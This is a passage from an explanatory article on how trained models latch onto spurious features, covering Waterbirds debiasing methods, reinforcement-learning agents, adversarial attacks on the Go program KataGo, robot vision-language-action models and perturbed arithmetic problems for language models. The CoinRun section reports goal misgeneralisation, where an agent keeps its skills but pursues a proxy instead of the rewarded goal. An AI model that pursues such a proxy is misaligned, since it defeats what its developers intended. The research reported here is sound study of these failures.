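*Pretraining*, which means training a system on a large and varied collection of data before it learns a particular task, is a stronger candidate. Photographs collected from many sources include cows on beaches and in snow, all with "cow" in the caption. That variety can partly replace environment labels. Text can also contain the missing knowledge directly, such as what the letter on an X-ray is for. A system that has learned this may have good reason to ignore the letter, even if every film in its new training set makes the letter look relevant.

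But then the system isn't working from the task's data alone. People wrote the captions and the textbooks, which reflect their sense of what matters. That helps when a task follows ordinary usage. Given Lin's coloured digits, a pretrained model would probably rely on shape, because people normally identify digits that way, and it would be wrong in the version where colour determines the label. An instruction could correct it, but a person would have to write one. Pretraining also can't separate features that always occur together in the data it uses.

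A model's intended use is the hardest thing for it to learn from data. A model trained on all of the cancer literature could learn how BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability are related, but it still couldn't infer from a set of labelled slides whether the hospital planned to use its predictions to choose samples for testing or to choose treatments.

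## Which training methods reduce reliance on spurious features?

Methods for reducing reliance on spurious features differ mainly in how much information a developer has to supply. IRM requires a record of which environment each example came from. Most other methods use *group labels*, which record an example's answer together with its spurious feature, such as "waterbird on land". Depending on the method, the developer needs group labels for all the training data, for a small set of examples, or not at all.

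### The Waterbirds dataset

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

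| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on land and half on water, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy on the rare groups. To calculate average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data.

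### Group labels on all the training data

The simplest method is *rebalancing*, in which the developer samples the training examples so that every group comes up equally often, or discards examples until the groups are the same size. With equal sampling, each of the 56 waterbirds on land comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. The background then no longer predicts the type of bird, but the training set still has only 56 different pictures of waterbirds on land.

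*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) shifts the balance during training towards whichever group the model is doing worst on. It minimises the highest average loss of any group in the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$. The weights start out equal, and training repeats these steps:

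1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q\ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

If $\eta_q$ is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other's grows about 2.7-fold with every hundred draws from each group.

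With ordinary training settings, the objective often made little difference, because large networks can memorise their training examples. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, the worst group's loss can barely fall any further. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the celebrity photographs with few blond men, was 41.1% with either ERM or group DRO. Waterbirds was an exception, with 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for group DRO.

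Group DRO did much better with strong *regularisation*, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. When Sagawa and colleagues made the usual penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% for group DRO but fell to 21.3% for ERM. A network that can't memorise the exceptions has to get some training examples wrong. With ERM, these tend to be rare examples because errors on them add little to the average loss, whereas in group DRO those errors determine the loss. This explanation fits Puli's experiment, in which a model used the spurious feature for most examples and memorised the rest.

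Networks also memorise small groups more easily than large ones. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the smaller group even when the two losses are equal before the adjustment. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

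These were the paper's 2019 results after a wider search over training settings. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet or, for MNLI, on ordinary text.

| Dataset | ERM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | Rebalancing, average (%) | Rebalancing, worst group (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
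| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Rebalancing provided most of the improvement on the two image datasets. On MNLI, where the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", rebalancing did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group there. Some groups are harder to fit than others, and fixed sampling rates can't adjust for this during training.

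Training with approximate groups still helps. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) can do worse than empirical risk minimization (ERM) on a group that the developer leaves out. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any division of a population contains at least one group whose omission means that either ERM already solves the group DRO problem, or some solution to that problem does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

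### Group labels on a small set

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which requires much less computation. It relies on the structure of a typical classifier, whose last layer computes a weighted sum of the values it receives from the rest of the network.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the biased data.
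2. Take a small held-out set in which all the groups are the same size. Run it through the network and record the values $z$ that reach the last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression to predict the label from $z$. Leave the rest of the network unchanged.

This can work only if $z$ already contains enough information about the core feature. To test whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

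| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst group, original test pictures (%) | Worst group, grey backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on test images with grey backgrounds. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background did almost as well on the same test. It had learned to recognise the birds themselves, but when a background was present, the background had more influence on its predictions.

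Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output for a picture was roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and the forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the picture as "landbird". A new last layer that changes the forest's contribution from −3 to −1 raises the total to 1, which corrects the answer without the network learning anything more about birds.

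The networks might have learned about birds from ImageNet before they were trained on Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like Shah's, with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, networks given a new last layer could classify the harder images almost as well as a network trained on those images alone. When the digit always agreed with the label, the original networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Networks given a new last layer still did well if the harder images showed clothes or other digits, but not if they showed cars and trucks.

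This result qualifies the earlier evidence for simplicity bias. The answers of Shah's networks didn't depend on the complex feature, but the networks may still have learned something about it. The result also agrees with LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, in which the trained network contained both features.

Some useful information may be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted the new classifier to values selected from all layers and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

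A developer can also use a small set of examples with group labels to predict the labels missing from the rest. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains one model to predict groups, then a second with group DRO on the predicted groups.

### No group labels on the training data

Without group labels, most methods look for neglected examples among a model's mistakes. *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a simple version, known as JTT:

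1. Train a model with ERM and some regularisation.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model, giving the listed examples extra weight.

JTT assumes that the first model's errors are mostly examples on which the spurious feature is misleading. If the first model memorises the training data, it makes no errors and the list is empty. The list can also fill up with mislabelled examples. Suppose the first model classifies Waterbirds purely by background, and a random 5% of the pictures have the wrong label. The list will contain about 228 correctly labelled pictures whose background doesn't match the bird and about 228 mislabelled pictures whose background does, so half of the extra weight will go to wrong labels.

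LfF and EIIL, which Lin and colleagues tested on coloured digits, also assume that the first model learned the shortcut. EIIL therefore failed on the digits for which a model trained the ordinary way had learned the core feature.

Training on equal numbers of each class can also help and requires no group labels, according to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*. Discarding landbirds from Waterbirds until the two classes are equally common would reduce the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds on land from about 62:1 to 19:1, making a forest weaker evidence for "landbird". But it would also raise the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds on water from about 6:1 to 19:1, making a lake stronger evidence for "waterbird".

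Gourabathina and colleagues combine the search for neglected examples with a correction to the last layer. Their method, *MARLA*, sets aside a fifth of the training data and records the probability $p$ that an ERM-trained network assigns to each correct answer. It weights each example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $\gamma$ controls how much more the poorly predicted examples count. It then finds the few directions in $z$ along which the weighted examples vary most, and fits a correction to the network's output that can use only those directions, which is why the method is called rank-constrained adaptation.

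Replacing the last layer of image networks pretrained on ImageNet, with the new layer restricted to a few directions, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA, without lowering average accuracy on either dataset. Replacing the last layer without that restriction gave 82.0% on Waterbirds. With a pretrained language model on MNLI, the restricted method raised worst-group accuracy only from 66.4% to 69.7%.

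These results come from the method's developers. They used the standard data splits and chose settings by accuracy on whichever of the two bird types the model classified less accurately. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the birds of each type are on the "wrong" background, so that choice still benefited from somebody's knowledge of the spurious feature. Like JTT, the method can treat mislabelled examples as neglected ones, and like DFR, it can't recover a feature that is missing from $z$.

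### Choosing which model to keep

Each method has settings to adjust, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. A developer usually tries several settings and keeps the model that does best on validation data. Choosing by average accuracy on data with the same biases as the training data can favor a model that still relies on the shortcut.

Average accuracy can hide large gains on small groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the examples in the average, so classifying another 30% of them correctly raises it by only 0.35 percentage points. A half-point drop in accuracy on landbirds on land more than cancels that gain. In Sagawa's results, choosing by average accuracy would have selected ERM on all three datasets and rejected the adjustment for small groups on Waterbirds.

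How researchers choose a model also affects the results of methods that train without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues cite JTT's original accuracy of 86.7% on the worst Waterbirds group and 81.1% on the worst CelebA group, for models chosen using group labels on validation data. When they reran JTT and chose models without group labels, it scored 71.2% and 48.3%, and the CelebA score was lower than ERM's. The original and repeated runs may differ in other ways, but gaps this large suggest that much of JTT's benefit depended on using group labels to choose the model.

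### Do the gains hold up?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested methods meant for data from sources absent from training. Results from earlier papers were hard to compare because the papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a shared testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing models, and gave every method the same kind of random search over its settings. A careful implementation of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the best specialised methods across all the datasets. They conclude that a method for this problem is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose a model.

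Results from DomainBed, a shared testbed, can be hard to reproduce. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the testbed's published code and random seeds searched different settings from those used for the published results.

DomainBed's results are compatible with those on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds test changes the proportions of four groups that all occur in training, and group DRO uses the group labels during training. DomainBed tests models on new domains, which may differ in ways that no training group represents. But DomainBed does give a reason to check how well researchers tuned the ERM baseline. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 6.7% to 63.7% in Sagawa's experiments, depending on regularisation, and reached 73.8% in Kirichenko's.

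In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which tests correction methods when counterexamples are extremely scarce. They used five image datasets. Four had a controlled spurious feature:

- the background brightness behind a small square
- the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people
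- gender, in a test of hair colour
- the colour cast of tissue slides from two hospitals

They made two versions of each, with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. Each rare group had only eight training and two validation pictures. The fifth dataset contained 1,507 real images of ovarian follicles, in which size correlated with the stage of development.

For each of the nine versions, Delzer and Bender trained a network from scratch with ERM and then applied five corrections to it. DFR and group DRO were two of them. The other three use tools for explaining a network's decisions:

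- *P-ClArC* finds a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes differences along it.
- *RR-ClArC* finds the same kind of direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) uses a diffusion model to edit each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.

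The table averages the study's test results over the nine versions, with correct group labels for every method except CFKD, which doesn't use them.

| Correction | Mean accuracy across groups (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy across groups on six of the nine versions. It did not improve the mean on one version of the hospital slides, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO and P-ClArC gave smaller gains, but they improved the mean on every version.

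The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Bender helped develop it, and a network trained on balanced data acted as the teacher in place of a human expert. CFKD needs no group labels, but an actual expert would have had to judge about 4,000 edited pictures for each of the smaller datasets.

The design also put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on pictures the network had already trained on, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out ones. With eight pictures per group, there were 32 in total. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. The follicle data had 93 pictures per group, which the network had not fully memorised, and DFR raised the mean across groups from 72.5% to 82.7%. Group DRO faced a similar problem because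 Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had finished training, instead of using it from the start.

They also tried to produce group labels automatically with SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps of the network's decisions. It worked well for background brightness but gave no usable labels for gender, where the clusters often followed background colour instead. In the worst case they used, only 20% of the pictures assigned to a rare group belonged there.

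Choosing a model was unreliable even with correct labels. With two validation pictures in a rare group, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time, so if 20 such models guessed independently, at least one would almost certainly get a perfect score. On one version of the hair-colour data, the P-ClArC setting with the best validation score did not have the best test score. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a better criterion than average accuracy only if the validation set has enough examples from the rare groups to measure it.

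## How narrow is the skill of systems trained to act?

A classifier's mistake is a wrong label, but a single mistake by a program that plays a game or controls a robot arm can take the program into situations that training never covered, because each of its choices affects what it sees next.

The game-playing programs below learned by *reinforcement learning*. Each program, called an agent, tries actions and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so that the agent collects more reward. Its training examples are the situations it got into during its own play.

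### Breakout with the paddle moved

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested agents on layouts of the game that the agents had not trained on. The ball and bricks followed the same rules in every version. The agents used A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method at the time. The researchers compared them with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules about how objects affect one another and uses those rules to plan.

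| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image plus object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in the air | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C did badly on all the altered versions, but without its score on the standard game, we can't tell how much the changes lowered its score. It had trained on only 200,000 frames, so it may not have been very good even before the changes. Its scores also varied enormously, and the 0.6 for the raised paddle has a standard deviation of 20.

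Another of the paper's experiments is easier to interpret, because both systems trained on the same game until they stopped improving. Hitting a brick earned or lost a point depending on its colour, and the colours were placed randomly during training. In the test, all the bricks that earned points were on one side and all those that lost points were on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the side that earned points and averaged 5.8 points. A3C favoured neither side, and averaged 1.6 with object labels and −3.8 without them.

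### How many levels are enough?

Researchers at the time usually tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, so they didn't even have an i.i.d. test. To provide one, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which a program generates as many levels as needed. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin gives a reward.

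They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small three-layer network and by a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
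| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agents failed a third of the new levels, whereas a person who had finished 100 levels of a game like this would hardly notice that the next one was new. In a maze game from the same paper, the performance gap between old and new mazes was still about 15 percentage points with 8,000 training mazes, and closing it took more than 64,000.

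This is overfitting, because the new levels come from the same source as the old ones, and training on more levels fixes it. Several standard methods for reducing overfitting in image classification also helped. Adding randomness, such as sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one, helped more, probably because it makes a memorised sequence of moves less useful.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In almost all of the games, agents overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. Larger networks did better on new levels.

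The researchers also trained agents the older way, with the levels always in the same order and every attempt starting from the first. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can't learn that a feature is spurious from a hundred thousand training levels if they all share that feature. In every CoinRun training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, so an agent that simply ran to the right earned as much reward as one that aimed for the coin.

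Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. In a *capability failure*, the agent dies or gets stuck instead. Both can give the same low score, so researchers have to look at what the agent did to tell them apart.

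Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment. One is that the system was pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is that it was following a fixed set of responses $d$ with no aim:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each reward or set of responses was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation means that the system earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers tried the calculation on artificial paths across a grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and about 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The sums quickly become impractical for larger environments, so for CoinRun the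 researchers relied on watching the agent's behaviour.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can overstate how much it seeks the coin, because the coin is often on its route. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues similarly estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agent missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

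"Run to the right" is only a guess about what the agent had learned. It could have been heading for the wall at the end, where the coin had always been. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

The training method also produces a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although the reward had been correct throughout.

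Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in new levels.

This contrasts with the Waterbirds results, where networks still relied on the background even though 5% of the pictures were counterexamples. A plausible reason is that the agent had far more counterexamples in absolute terms. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, which is too many for an agent to memorise easily, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land.

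Varied training doesn't always work so quickly. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. Widening the region where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Two further experiments in Langosco's paper show that position isn't the only feature an agent can pursue by mistake:

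- An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the developer wanted.
- Another agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

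In training, the keys were useful only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that substitutes for the reward, such as keys, are easier to learn because they occur more often than the reward or because they use simpler features. The second explanation fits the simplicity bias of image networks.

### Superhuman Go programs

Even very capable systems can have these problems. Researchers tested KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and is far better than any human player. It learned by playing against itself and normally searches through possible continuations before each move.

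*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the opponent plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

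An opponent can beat the Go program KataGo by creating unusual positions in which KataGo's stones form a large closed loop. KataGo fails to protect the loop, and the opponent captures it. Other strong Go programs lost to the same strategy, and human experts could use it without a computer's help.

This looks like narrow competence. A program that plays only against itself trains on the positions its own style produces, and it may rarely encounter a threatened loop of stones. KataGo's developer offered another explanation, that convolutional networks learn to use small areas of the board to predict whether stones are safe, and that this method fails for large groups.

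In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, part of KataGo's own training since December 2022, started a small share of games from loop positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent to find a weakness and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can combine information from the whole board at once. The table gives the amount of search used for each result, because more search makes a Go program stronger.

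| Defended program | Opponent | Search per move (positions) | Opponent's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained on loops | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New strategy without loops | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained on loops | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81 |
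| KataGo after nine rounds | The same new opponent | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Retrained on loops | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences did work against opponents the programs had already trained on. KataGo's own loop training stopped the original opponent completely, and with enough search, the versions from the nine rounds nearly always beat earlier opponents. Training and search together also gave substantial protection against one new opponent, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows.

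But most of the successful new strategies were variations on the loop, with different sizes or different stones inside. People see these variations as minor and find them all about equally easy to defend against. The networks seem to have learned about particular loops without learning the general idea. The transformer also lost, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause.

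These are worst-case results against opponents trained to find a weakness, so they are weak evidence of how KataGo does in ordinary games. An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels fails on a third of new ones, even though those levels weren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses. KataGo's skill is much broader than that agent's, but it has gaps that ordinary play doesn't reveal.

### Robots that take instructions

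A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations of the robot doing tasks. They expect the original model to have some grasp of words like "bowl" and "left" already, so the demonstrations mostly need to teach it how to move.

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed on more than 90% of attempts in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) retested three of them, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Their success rates fell drastically when the objects were in different places or the task changed slightly, even when the new task combined parts of the training tasks.

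*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a larger test, with 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares several models trained only on the original tasks. Here are the success rates for four of them, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Model | Camera | Robot's starting position | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout | All |
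|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 1 | 4 | 23 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 29 | 16 |
| UniVLA (2025) | 2 | 46 | 70 | 69 | 81 | 21 | 32 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56 | 32 | 80 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 74 | 70 |
| LaST0 (2026) | 80 | 36 | 82 | 87 | 89 | 78 | 69 | 73 |

Newer models are much better overall, so the near-total failures of 2024 are no longer typical. Developers have also made progress without training on altered tasks. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that its models outperformed earlier ones after training only on standard LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports a model that succeeded on 98.2% of the original tasks, 96.2% with a changed starting position, 94.1% with a new background and 91.2% with a changed instruction. Camera changes and large rearrangements of the objects remained a problem.

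The improvements vary by model. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made a robot model much less sensitive to visual changes but left it weak when the instruction or the robot's starting position changed. All these scores come from simulation. LIBERO-Plus is also public, so developers can tune their methods to it.

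LIBERO-Plus's instruction scores are hard to interpret. The benchmark uses language models to rewrite the instructions, for instance by adding distracting context (*See What Matters*, 2026). But the scene stays the same, so a robot that ignores the instruction and works out the task from the scene would pass easily.

### When the picture and the instruction disagree

In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues tested whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) follow the instruction or a visual cue that accompanied it in training. They trained the models on pairs of tasks, each task with its own cue. In one LIBERO experiment, the cue was the camera angle, which differed greatly between the two tasks. In the test, they gave each instruction with the other task's camera angle and recorded how often the robot did the instructed task and how often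 it attempted the one that matched the angle.

π0 followed the camera angle in 99% of crossed trials and never completed the instructed task, although it succeeded 70% of the time on trials with the familiar pairing.

The remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the model's visual features. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

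where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ measures errors in the robot's movements, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures the classifier's errors and $w$ sets the strength of the effect. The classifier's parameters change to reduce its errors. For the visual part of the model, the method reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient, so that part changes to increase them.

The table gives results for crossed trials. SmolVLA is a smaller VLA, and SmolVLA-V1 is a version of it built on an older image-and-text model.

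| Setting and cue | Model | Followed cue, before (%) | Followed cue, after (%) | Did instructed task, before (%) | Did instructed task, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, camera angle | π0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| LIBERO, camera angle | π0.5 | 100 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| LIBERO, camera angle | SmolVLA | 0 | 0 | 10 | 73 |
| Simulated two-armed robot, background colour | π0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
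| Real robot, cup colour and a towel | SmolVLA | 27.5 | 0 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| Real robot, cup colour and a towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

SmolVLA's result on LIBERO is closer to a capability failure than to a shortcut, because it never went for the wrong bowl but completed only 10% of the crossed trials. In the two real-robot rows, both versions learned from the same kind of demonstrations but followed the cue at very different rates, which shows how much the underlying model matters.

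The visual features still contained the cue after task scrubbing, since classifiers trained afterwards could identify the task from them. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing during training, making the instruction a more reliable indicator of the task. Penalising π0 for relying on the image worked much less well, and π0 still followed the cue in 68% of crossed trials.

The results for π0.5 are less encouraging. One of its three training runs on LIBERO still followed the cue about 90% of the time after scrubbing, and its average success on familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The real-robot results come from one trained model per condition, with 40 crossed trials each.

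Gerigk and colleagues also chose $w$ partly by success on crossed trials, which a developer who didn't know about the cue couldn't do. They tested only two tasks at a time. It isn't clear how well scrubbing would work with many tasks, where the objects in view often give legitimate information about what the robot should do.

Demonstrations from varied camera angles would break the correlation directly, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But a program can generate another 2,000 CoinRun levels with almost no human effort, while somebody usually has to guide a real robot through each new demonstration.

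## Do language models fail when a familiar problem is altered or padded?

Written problems are much easier to vary than robot demonstrations because a short program can produce thousands of versions of a problem. Researchers can use these versions to test whether a language model can still do a task after small changes. The best-known tests use school arithmetic because the right answers seem beyond dispute, although part of the argument over these tests is about which answers are right.

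### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren, including 1,319 test questions. By 2024 the strongest models got about 95% of the test questions right, but some of those questions may have been in their training data. To check, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions that take the same steps to solve as the originals.

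The researchers tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and telling it to reason step by step. Most did worse on the new versions of the problems. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, got 87% of the 100 original problems right and 79.1% of the new versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored almost the same on both, with 95% and 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

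Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that a model matches each question to similar ones from its training and copies the steps. If so, the model's competence is narrow because it has no general method.

They also made the problems harder by adding clauses that require extra work, such as a second price drop during a long phone call. Adding two such clauses lowered the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 82.1% to 44.8%, and that of GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did not fall.

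### Oliver's kiwis

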